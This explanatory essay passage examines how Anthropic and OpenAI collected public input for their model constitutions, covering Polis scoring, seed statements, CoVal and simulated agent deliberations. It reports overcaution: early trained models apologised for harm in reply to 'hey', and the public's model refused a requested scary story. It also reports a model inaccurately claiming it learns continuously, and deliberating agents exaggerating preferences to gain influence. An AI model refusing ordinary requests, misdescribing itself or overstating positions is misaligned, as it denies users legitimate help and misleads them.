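AI companies have become conveners too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a document on how their models should behave, called a constitution at Anthropic and the Model Spec at OpenAI. Staff write both documents, but each company has also run a public-input exercise with about a thousand people. Anthropic had participants vote on rules without seeing the answers those rules would produce, while OpenAI had them rank answers without reading the rules.

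### Who could take part, and in what

Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape AI. The invitation, headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", limited the subject to the chatbot's behaviour. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they did not ask for public input on organisational or governance decisions.

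The team first had to decide which public to ask. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the same exercise, lists the alternatives the team considered, such as advertising on social media or starting from groups like Black in AI. The team chose a sample of US adults balanced by age, gender, income and geography, which it saw as a reasonable and manageable first step. The survey company that recruited the sample could not balance it by race.

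Two screening questions then narrowed the sample to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, participants had submitted confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product have not discussed it in the past month, so the 1,002 participants probably followed AI more closely than most Americans did.

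The team used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. Participants could add their own only after 30 votes, a rule meant to cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Until the launch, some of the team wanted a different platform, All Our Ideas, and had built a prototype. They chose Polis because they could work closely with its developers. The choice affected the later count, because Polis sorts voters into opinion groups and the team used those groups to pick the winning statements.

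The conveners supplied 21 seed statements so that the first voters would have something to vote on. In pilots without seeds, people had often proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. The conveners took seven of the seeds from Anthropic's constitution and wrote the rest to cover a range of views. They deliberately included two conflicting statements, one putting the common good above individual preferences or rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

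### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic and CIP agreed on the moderation criteria, but CIP alone applied them. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. It also removed those that asked for something technically infeasible or concerned the product's capabilities instead of its values. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the original.

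Removing nonsense and exact duplicates discards none of the public's views, but Anthropic acknowledges that some of the other removals were judgement calls. The conveners rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything and changing its constitution would not give it one. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but the statement also expressed a value, and the final result could not show how many people shared it. An AI agent in 2026 can email the police, so the same proposal would now be feasible.

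CIP rewrote statements where it could instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

### The consensus score

To choose among the 275 statements, the conveners used a score that Polis calls group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. Before the team removed invalid participants, the groups had 708 and 386 members. A statement's score is the estimated chance that a random member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for the second group:

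score = P(agree, first group) × P(agree, second group)

With more groups, the formula would multiply one such figure for each group. A score of 1 means everybody in both groups agrees, and a score of 0 means at least one group has nobody who agrees. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and statements needed about 0.723 to get into the public's constitution. The table applies the rule to four invented statements, using the two group sizes above to calculate overall support.

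| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | Just fails |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Passes |
| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | Fails |
| 75% | 98% | 83% | 0.74 | Passes |

The first two statements have almost the same overall support, but only the one with support spread evenly across the two groups passes. The third is the most popular of the four but fails, while the least popular passes. The conveners wanted this effect because it stops the larger group from imposing rules that many in the smaller group reject.

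A "pass" vote lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree" vote, because the score counts only agreement. If 80 per cent of each group agreed with a statement and everyone else passed, it would score 0.64 and fail even though nobody disagreed.

The conveners set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as the company's own. They counted 95 in the company's document, then worked down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 there too, which happened at a score of about 0.723. Two people split the public statements into ideas separately and then settled their differences. The team matched the two documents because it had not changed its training algorithm and thought the algorithm would work best on a text of similar length and density. The length of a document that Anthropic's staff had written therefore determined how much agreement the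 public's statements needed. If the staff had written a somewhat longer one, a statement with 90 and 80 per cent support in the two opinion groups would have passed.

Huang and colleagues accept that no cutoff was uniquely correct, and they describe alternatives. They could have counted the company's principles instead of its ideas, or kept every statement and given those with higher scores more influence in training.

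Some statements failed because few people wanted them, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", but the two clashing seeds about liberty and the common good failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. The rule cannot produce a compromise in such a case, so it leaves the subject out. The model's behaviour on that subject then depends on the fallback, which is its other principles and its earlier training.

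The rule also favors statements too vague to oppose. One principle in the public's constitution was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Almost nobody would vote against that, but it gives a model very little guidance.

### From statements to training

After picking the statements, the team merged those that overlapped. Three people did this separately and then agreed on a common version. Three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle, and ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. The final list had 75 principles, and Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints them alongside the company's 58.

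The team gave two reasons for merging duplicate statements. Each participant saw only some of the statements, so several people might have submitted the same idea without knowing it, and counting it several times would have been arbitrary. The team also didn't know how a long, repetitive text would affect training. But Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it struck the right balance.

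The company had not pruned its own constitution in this way, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. The team gave no extra weight to principles that participants cared about more, or to those with higher scores, so in the public's version a principle favouring the "more convenient" response has the same weight as one against encouraging people to hurt themselves.

The team then reworded the participants' statements by hand as principles for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, and tried to change as little as possible. In this method, a grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. Principles therefore usually begin "Choose the response that…". Participants had instead voted on statements about what the AI should or should not do, a format the team found clearer for the public.

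Even so, the new form changed what some of the public's statements meant. The statement that the AI should never sexually harass users became a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced a ban with a comparison based on how users would see the response. The team had considered putting each statement unchanged into a fixed template, but decided against it because the result would not have looked like the constitutions it knew would work.

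For training, the team reused the prompts on which it trained a second model to follow the company's constitution. The two models therefore differed only in their constitutions, which made them easier to compare. But some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. A principle about people with disabilities, for example, can have little effect on training if it applies to hardly any of the prompts. Anthropic calls the reuse "likely a mistake" and says the team noticed the problem too late.

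The first versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful earlier responses. Guided by human evaluations, the team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. The public might well have had views on how cautious a chatbot should be, but the 1,002 participants did not vote on it.

### What the public's model did differently

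The two models performed about equally on most tests. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and language, against 72.4 for the company's, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 85.2. Human raters found the models about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the company's model on harmlessness, a difference equivalent to choosing it in about 53 per cent of comparisons and only just statistically significant.

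The clearest difference was in stereotyping. The public's model showed less bias than the company's on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially for disability and physical appearance. The public's constitution, unlike the company's, asks for answers that are accessible to people with disabilities, which may explain part of the result. On a test built from opinion polls, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points worse than the company's at matching the answers of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often.

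Individual answers show more directly what the principles could do. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the company's replied that it had no view. The company's model wrote a very scary story about death when asked for one, but the public's model, whose constitution included a principle favouring the "least scary" response, refused. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model wrongly replied that it was learning continuously. Its constitution favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes.

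The team picked prompts that were likely to bring out such differences, so these examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. None of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution. But the scary story points to a weakness in asking people only about rules. Many people who agree that an AI shouldn't be scary would still want it to write a ghost story when they ask for one. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of how a model behaves.

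CIP called the experiment a success, and it did show that a company can train a working model on principles that outsiders voted for.

### Did the seeds matter?

According to both accounts of the exercise, the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants soon added so many more statements that only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. This makes it less likely that the seeds set the tone for everybody else. However, seeds were also candidates in the vote, and some of them won.

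Comparing the seeds with the final text shows that at least nine of the 21 are in the public's constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. So about one in eight of the public's principles contains wording that the conveners supplied. The seeds do not seem to have had an unfair advantage in the vote, since a little under half of them passed and the same was probably true of the other statements. Participants might also have proposed some of these ideas unprompted, such as a rule against racism, which most lists of rules for an AI would include.

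The seeds matter more for interpreting the results. Anthropic estimated that the two constitutions overlap by about 50 per cent in concepts and values. Its first example of a public principle resembling one of its own, on the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, is one of the seven seeds taken from the company's constitution. The public approved this principle by a wide margin but did not arrive at it independently.

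When Huang and colleagues asked both models whether they agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence in it, only the public's model answered yes. The conveners had also written that principle, though it was not in the company's constitution. The two "conflicting public statements" that Anthropic lists among those that failed are the seed statements about liberty and the common good.

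The pilots are also evidence that seeds affect what people write, since the conveners introduced them for that purpose. The seeds may have influenced only the form of the statements. Rerunning the exercise with different seeds would help show whether they also influenced the content.

### OpenAI's prompts, answers and criteria

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

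OpenAI gave each participant between 5 and 20 prompts that a user might send to a chatbot, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. It did not ask them to read the Model Spec, which is long. This gave OpenAI detailed reasoning about concrete cases, which Anthropic's exercise lacked, but it also meant that OpenAI chose every subject. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prompts covered 12 principles of the Spec on which people could plausibly differ, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Participants with concerns outside those principles had no prompt on which to raise them.

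A language model produced different opinions about what the ideal answer would be, then wrote answers to match them. OpenAI also says that one of the four answers came from its model GPT-4o. Generating a range of opinions makes it less likely that all four answers will share one outlook. But a ranking shows only which of the four a person likes best, not whether that answer was excellent or merely the least bad.

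After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria that OpenAI supplied for what a good answer should do or avoid. The scale ran from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things to avoid. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. OpenAI showed these to no one else, so each has only one rating, from the person who wrote it. On Polis, by contrast, statements that passed moderation went to other participants for a vote.

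This difference also affects the scoring. In January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria as a public dataset called CoVal, with a method for scoring any answer to one of the prompts. Each criterion that an answer satisfies adds its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people gave a supplied criterion an average rating of 6. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion adds 12 points. A criterion that a participant wrote can add at most 10 points, even if its author gave it the highest possible rating.

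There is good reason to trust a rating from 16 people more than one from a single person, but the participants' criteria had only one rating each because of how OpenAI designed the study. Hitzig and colleagues recognise that the supplied criteria may have anchored people's responses or missed concerns that mattered to them.

### Full and core versions of CoVal

After cleaning, CoVal contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. Language models did much of the cleaning, removing criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or too subjective to apply. They did part of the work that CIP's moderators had done in Anthropic's exercise.

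The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Some criteria favoured giving both sides and letting the user decide, while another favoured taking a clear, one-sided stance. Both kinds had positive average ratings. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. For the basic income question, it keeps the request for pros and cons and drops the request for a stance. Language models and human reviewers selected these criteria together.

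Someone who read only the core version would not learn that participants had disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in the group. They published the full version so that others could combine the criteria differently. Outsiders can therefore check this selection, unlike, for example, a chair's private decision to leave a motion off the agenda.

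To test whether the scores reflect what people want, the team had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. The criteria evidently capture something about these people's preferences, but they only weakly predict what any one person will prefer.

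### What the 80 per cent measured

OpenAI's headline result was that people agreed with the Model Spec about 80 per cent of the time. Participants had not read the Spec, so the company gave it to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same four answers as participants, following the Spec. The 80 per cent is the average agreement between people's rankings and the model's.

So the figure depends on how the model read the Spec. OpenAI cites a rule that the assistant should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply differently. The company also points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences. If that led it to favour answers people tend to like, the measured agreement would be higher than the text of the Spec alone would produce.

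The result also does not mean that 80 per cent of people approve of the Spec. Someone could agree with most of the rankings and still object strongly to one rule, or to a company writing the rules. The average also hides where the disagreements were. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and the gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figures for the more contentious topics are the useful ones for revising the Spec, and OpenAI concentrated on the largest gaps.

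### Which changes OpenAI made

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher could pick up subtler points, such as how people wanted the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach would be hard to use with many more participants.

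Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, other changes already under way and risks that individual rankings could not reveal. The company adopted some, deferred others and set some aside. It says it is less likely to adopt a proposal that would change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. At the top are the rules that users and developers cannot override.

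OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new text left the main prohibition in place but clarified that such content was allowed on any topic, including a specific politician or party, if it was for an unspecified or broad audience.

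LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes two other requests that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

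These reasons are not obviously bad. A person ranking four answers to one request has little cause to consider a campaign that sends a million such requests, and participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety. But the public had no way to dispute the reasons. In the known cases, OpenAI added what participants wanted to the Spec when it clarified an existing rule, but not when it would have loosened one.

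OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so it may have misread what they meant. Elsewhere in the same account, it says the only way to know would be to ask people directly about a proposed change and its effects. The members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly saw a draft of their ballot and got it changed, but OpenAI's participants saw no draft. Asking them again would apparently have been practical, since 685 of them came back to rank new answers for CoVal.

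According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 contained several improvements based on this public input. The notes on the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 do not attribute any changes to the input.

### Public input in the 2026 documents

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company writes the Spec. It says that public feedback from forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs" has led to many changes since the first version. It presents collective alignment as one way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

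According to the same account, anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI updates the Spec in response to problems that the public raises or staff find, changes in company policy, and new products. Members of the public can therefore influence the Spec, but they cannot put a change to a vote or block one.

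Public input had a small but identifiable effect on Claude. In 2024 Anthropic added one of the 75 principles, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It credited the idea to its exercise with CIP.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer prose constitution that explains the company's reasoning. Staff wrote it and took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. They did not hold a public vote on the text or base it on the 75 principles. The prose form also makes it harder to add winning statements from the public as separate lines, as the 2023 exercise did, because somebody has to decide where each statement belongs in the argument and how it affects the rest of the text.

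### Interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic later consulted far more people without asking them to vote. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to tell an AI interviewer what they hoped for and feared from AI, and about 81,000 did. They answered in their own words, and a model then sorted the answers into categories.

Open questions remove one limit of both earlier exercises. People did not have to choose among four answers or react to someone else's statements, so they could raise concerns the company had not thought of. Having this many participants also makes it easier to find views that only a few people in a thousand hold.

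Unlike a vote, however, the interviews had no single proposal put to everyone and no rule for deciding whether it passed. Even if many people say they are worried about AI and jobs, most of them might not support a particular rule about how Claude should talk about jobs. The participants were also Claude users who had accepted an invitation, so the interviews missed people who avoid AI, perhaps because they fear its effects.

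A convener who offers no set options still has to choose how to summarize people's answers. If an interviewer asked the three members of the budget committee what they wanted, one summary could report that two out of three want the town to spend more. Another could report that two out of three want no new money for parks and two out of three want none for roads. Both would be accurate, but they would suggest different budgets, just as the committee reached different budgets depending on how it divided the question.

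## How much power the framers of AI public input hold

### No chain of votes

McKelvey's theorem concerns a series of votes in which each winner faces a new rival. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI held such a series. On Polis, people voted on each statement by itself, so a later statement could not defeat an earlier one. OpenAI's participants ranked four answers at once, and the CoVal method gives each answer a number, so the answers cannot form a cycle in which each loses to another. If three answers score 12, 10 and 7, the one with 12 beats the other two.

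So nobody could have led the participants, vote by vote, to a chatbot they all disliked. A series of votes on whole constitutions might not have taken them far either, because about a thousand people with varied opinions would probably have had a small yolk.

The statements did compete in a weaker sense, because Anthropic had limited the number of distinct ideas. Another popular statement with new ideas could have pushed out a statement near the cutoff, even if the votes on the excluded statement had stayed the same.

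Scoring statements separately can also approve rules that clash. In the budget committee, for example, a majority favours more spending overall, but separate majorities oppose new money for parks and new money for roads. Anthropic's high cutoff made such a result much less likely. A statement that scores 0.723 has at least 85 per cent agreement on average across the two opinion groups. If six statements contradict one another when taken together, a person with consistent views agrees with at most five of them, or 83 per cent, so all six cannot pass, although seven such statements could. The Nakamura number uses the same kind of counting. The argument assumes that the people who voted on each statement were typical of their group, and it does not cover principles that are compatible in general but conflict over a particular request.

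### What the companies did control

The companies had much more control over the options. Both exercises were limited to how a chatbot should behave, so someone who thought the most urgent question was how fast companies should release new models had no good place to say so. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* similarly complains that in experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the labs set the agenda, key questions are often excluded and the results aren't binding.

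Both companies also divided the question by having participants judge single statements, or answers to single prompts, rather than vote on a whole constitution or a finished model. A person can agree with twenty separate rules that favor caution and still dislike a chatbot that follows all twenty. Anthropic's overcautious first models were an extreme case of this problem.

The companies' existing rules were the fallback, and they stay in force on any subject that the exercise leaves out or fails to settle. In a school budget vote, a superintendent needs a majority and can use a bad fallback to frighten voters into approving the budget. The companies did not ask participants to approve anything, so they had no reason to use the fallback as a threat. A company could, however, keep a rule it likes by never asking about it, which is gatekeeping. Nothing in either company's account suggests that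 it avoided a subject for this reason, and OpenAI did ask about erotica and political persuasion, where it could expect disagreement.

The companies could also refuse the result, as OpenAI did when participants wanted political messages tailored to particular audiences. An agenda setter with a veto has little need to steer a vote. Choosing the questions mainly lets a company influence what people later believe the public wants. That influence can matter a good deal, because critics and regulators will find it harder to attack a rule that a thousand people seem to have endorsed. The same belief can also work against the company, which has to explain itself if it publishes a popular request and then refuses it.

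### Who appears divided

Polis forms its opinion groups from people's votes on statements, so the groups depend on which statements the moderators admit. A statement that nearly everyone accepts does not separate people into groups. If moderators had removed every statement about religion, the results could not have shown a division over religion.

The groups then affect which statements pass. Suppose 88 of 100 participants agree with a statement. If the other statements have divided people over something unrelated, about 88 per cent of each group will agree, and the score of 0.77 will meet Anthropic's cutoff. But if the other statements have put all 12 non-supporters into a group of 40, agreement is 100 per cent in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller one. The score is then 0.70 and the statement fails, although nobody has voted differently on it.

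Conveners often write many of the statements that sort participants into opinion groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines 119 Polis conversations. In the median conversation, the convener wrote 17.6 per cent of the eventual statements as seeds before voting began, and in the most extreme one 77 per cent. Anthropic's 21 seeds were no more than about 8 per cent of its total, so its participants wrote a larger share than in most of these conversations. Across the 119 conversations, 29.4 per cent of votes on seeds were disagreements, against 17.0 per cent for participants' statements. The reason is unclear, but conveners may try to cover the range of opinion, while participants may copy the kind of statement they see others accepting. Either way, seeds probably influence the opinion groups out of proportion to their number.

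The 80 per cent agreement with the Model Spec that OpenAI reported depends on the mix of prompts. If the company had added an equal number of uncontroversial prompts with 96 per cent agreement, the average would have been 88 per cent, even though nobody's opinion of the Spec had changed.

### The conveners' defence

The conveners have good answers to much of this criticism. Participants in Anthropic's exercise could add their own statements, and in pilots without seed statements, participants had drifted off topic. Any exercise also needs a scope. If a company asked a thousand people what to do about AI in general, many would answer about taxes, schools or weapons, and the company could not train a chatbot to carry out those answers.

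Removing statements also made the votes more informative. The 38,252 votes average 139 for each of the 275 remaining statements. Over all 1,127 contributed statements, they would have averaged 34, with only about 12 from the smaller opinion group, which is too few for a reliable score.

Outsiders can also check some of the work, because both exercises produced data that others can use. For *C3AI*, a study of how to write constitutions for AI models, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the 20 statements from Anthropic's exercise with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. They left out the finished public constitution because researchers had modified the statements to make it. Anyone else who distrusts the convener's editing can also work from the original statements. But the published votes don't show how much support there would have been for statements that moderators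 removed before many people could vote on them.

Even when it is clear that the convener made a choice, finding out whether that choice changed the result requires a comparison, such as the one Oregon provided when its voters changed the fallback for school budgets. Neither company ran its exercise again with different questions.

Opinion polls give a rough idea of how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from that year, each with its own wording. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent. The polls differed in their samples and dates too, so wording does not explain the whole range. All five found a majority, so the choice among these questions would not have changed the result of a simple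 majority vote, though it would have under a rule that required 70 per cent.

Answers to questions about abstract principles may be easier to influence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Most people will agree that an AI should "respect autonomy", for example, but their agreement may be a poor guide to which answers they would want from it. If people's support for a principle depends on how someone asks about it, different procedures would produce different constitutions. A convener could test for this by presenting a principle in two equivalent forms and comparing the support for each.

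### Quick agreement on rules, conflict over budgets

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) compared different forms of question, mostly in experiments where language models played the people being consulted. All but one of the team work only at Google DeepMind. They tested a consultation in which each AI agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. Another agent, the Policy Writer, drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

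In 1,000 of these deliberations, agents representing five simulated people wrote three to ten rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest point the design allowed, because the agents already agreed. The task made agreement easy, since a list of up to ten rules can include everyone's favourite. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's text in 90 per cent of cases, but they also found it in another group's text in 69 per cent. The texts were much alike, with 916 of the 1,000 requiring a human to approve some kind of action. Only 35 protected agents from being penalised for reporting a problem.

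Anthis and colleagues had the agents divide a budget among four preset priorities to bring out disagreement. On privacy, these were requiring consent for the use of personal data, restricting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and letting people own their data and be paid for it. The agents now had to give less to one priority if they gave more to another, and the outcomes varied more.

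A convener could therefore report consensus or conflict about AI policy depending on the form of the question. The comparison is imperfect because the drafting was about swarms and the budgets covered six other topics. The team also worded the four priorities to spread the simulated people's preferences fairly evenly across them, so the amount of conflict partly reflects the design. Because the shares had to add up to 100 per cent, nobody could propose spending the money on something else.

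The main experiment had 5,947 deliberations over budgets. The team randomly varied how each agent argued, when it spoke and which model it ran on, then measured how similar the group's budget was to the one wanted by the person the agent represented. If that person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, a fifth of the money goes to different priorities than the person wanted, and the similarity is 80. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or stated the percentages their person wanted. Among the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

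A repeat with 6,000 deliberations, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models, found the same pattern.

| Change to one agent | Effect on similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a ten-step scale | +0.34 |
| Speaking one place later | +0.44 |
| Stating the person's preferred percentages | +2.45 |
| Exaggerating those percentages | +2.12 |
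| A more analytical style | No significant effect |

These effects are sizable compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. Similarity averaged 75.0 for people whose agent took part, and 68.8 when the team compared the same people's wishes with the budgets of groups they were not in, so representation gained a person about 6.2 points. Agents who spoke last did 1.75 points better than those who spoke first, more than a quarter of that gain. The team asked for messages of between 5 and 100 words. At 0.36 points per ten words, the longest would be worth about 3.4 points more than the shortest.

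The advantage of speaking late resembles the power of the town council's chair, who could get any building chosen by holding it back for the last vote. The cause must be different, since the agents did not vote and no option dropped out. Perhaps the Policy Writer gives more weight to what it has just read, or a late speaker can answer everyone else. Whoever designs such a system sets the speaking order and the word limit, and so holds a kind of agenda power that does not depend on cycles. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but they have not tested this.

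Simulation cannot show how people would behave. Anthis and colleagues say that their simulated people are unlikely to match any real population. The simulated people were also easy to satisfy, while people who join a real consultation may have a grievance. So the experiments do not show that human groups give way to late or long-winded speakers. They are better evidence about consultations that AI agents carry out, because in that case the agents are real and only the people they represent are simulated. But the team used only one model as the Policy Writer, and a different one might weigh the messages differently.

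### What 746 people thought of it

The team then tried the budget task on 746 American adults. Each went through three procedures in random order, on randomly chosen topics. In one, the person discussed the budget with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then joined the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone.

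People gave direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1, so the agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The study's headline figures are higher. They show agents closing 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction, which was measured in a separate questionnaire, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them, so those who sent an agent had somewhat less occasion to reconsider. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Eighty per cent were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate the system.

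These ratings do not show whether participants accepted the agenda. All three procedures gave participants a topic and four priorities, so nobody compared them with a procedure in which people chose their own, and people seldom notice the lack of an option that nobody has mentioned. Participants also did not talk with one another. When the team asked them to compare using an agent with having a discussion among humans, they split evenly.

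### Does the wording of a principle matter?

A convener who turns the public's statements into instructions for a model makes further choices, and some evidence suggests that these choices affect what the model does. Kyrychenko and colleagues gave a small language model 185 principles and had it use each one to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched people's preferences 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The odds of a match were 27 per cent higher for principles about what an answer should do than for principles about what it should avoid. An increase of that size would raise a match rate of 55 per cent to about 61 per cent.

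The pattern reversed after training. The team trained a model on Anthropic's 58 principles, and another model compared its answers with the original model's. The trained model won 63 per cent of comparisons on a principle against aggression, but only 25 per cent on one about putting humanity first. The principles people would most readily endorse may therefore be hard for a model to learn. But the positive and negative principles differed in content as well as wording, so neither result isolates the effect of wording.

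Studies differ on how much wording alone matters. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), seven models played a shared-resource game whose instructions mentioned an indefensible default. Four largely rejected the default under one wording, but three of those four followed it after a trivial rewording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that paraphrasing a question changed models' preferences only about a third as much as changing the setting they were working in.

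These two studies were about prompts, and models might respond differently to wording in training. An effect is more likely where the convener's rewriting also changes the meaning, as it did with Anthropic's principle on sexual harassment. Anthropic did not train a model on the participants' original wording, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### What each remedy would remove

A company could measure the effect of its questions by having several teams, including some of its critics, each write a set of statements or prompts. It would then assign participants to the sets at random and end each set with the same few questions. With 1,000 participants and four sets, answers to a shared question would have to differ by about 9 percentage points between two sets to stand out from chance. Detecting smaller differences would require more participants. The company would still control the choice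 of options because it picks the teams, but everyone could see how much that choice mattered.

Letting participants set the agenda would take more power from the framers. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* invited readers to use Polis to suggest and vote on topics for CIP's assemblies. In remarks published by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, the country's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, described a larger version in which people set the agenda online for regional assemblies that feed into a global one. This would make gatekeeping harder, as Ostbelgien's permanent council does. *The Challenge of Global Deliberative Democracy* (2020) mentions the Ostbelgien model as a way to bring unforeseen issues before global assemblies, but leaves open how those assemblies should set their agendas. An open online process also has problems, since it needs opening statements and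 attracts people who already care about the subject.

A final vote on the text would stop staff from changing its meaning after the participants leave. It would also let people judge the rules as a whole. But a yes-or-no vote would give the drafter the school superintendent's power over participants who dislike the existing rules. That power would be weaker only if participants could amend the draft first, as the members of Ireland's assembly did with their ballot.

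Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a council of 100 people from across the United States select, but not draft, three AI constitutions after three months of training. Some of the candidates would come from the AI labs, and experts in government and industry would compile the training materials. The labs would give up some control over the result, but they would keep much of their control over which constitutions the council could choose from.

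Another remedy is to keep conflicting views in the document. Anthropic's rule dropped two conflicting statements about liberty and the common good, which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) would keep. It proposes that a constitution for a country's own AI model mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would have a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who proposed each and why. The same body would draft every version, so that the losing side does not end up with the worse text.

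This would make it harder for a convener to make people appear to agree by leaving out their disagreements. But the drafting body would decide which points count as contested. In computer simulations, the process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens when people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. Assuming this much good faith sets aside much of the worry that the framers themselves may have an interest in the result.

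Publishing reasons for refusals leaves the veto in place but makes it harder to use. OpenAI gave reasons for its two known refusals. It could also have sent those reasons to the participants and reported how many found them convincing. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly state values at the start and later review whether institutions acted on them. Somebody outside the company would then judge its reasons, while institutions would still handle emergencies and sensitive information.

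### A convener outside the labs

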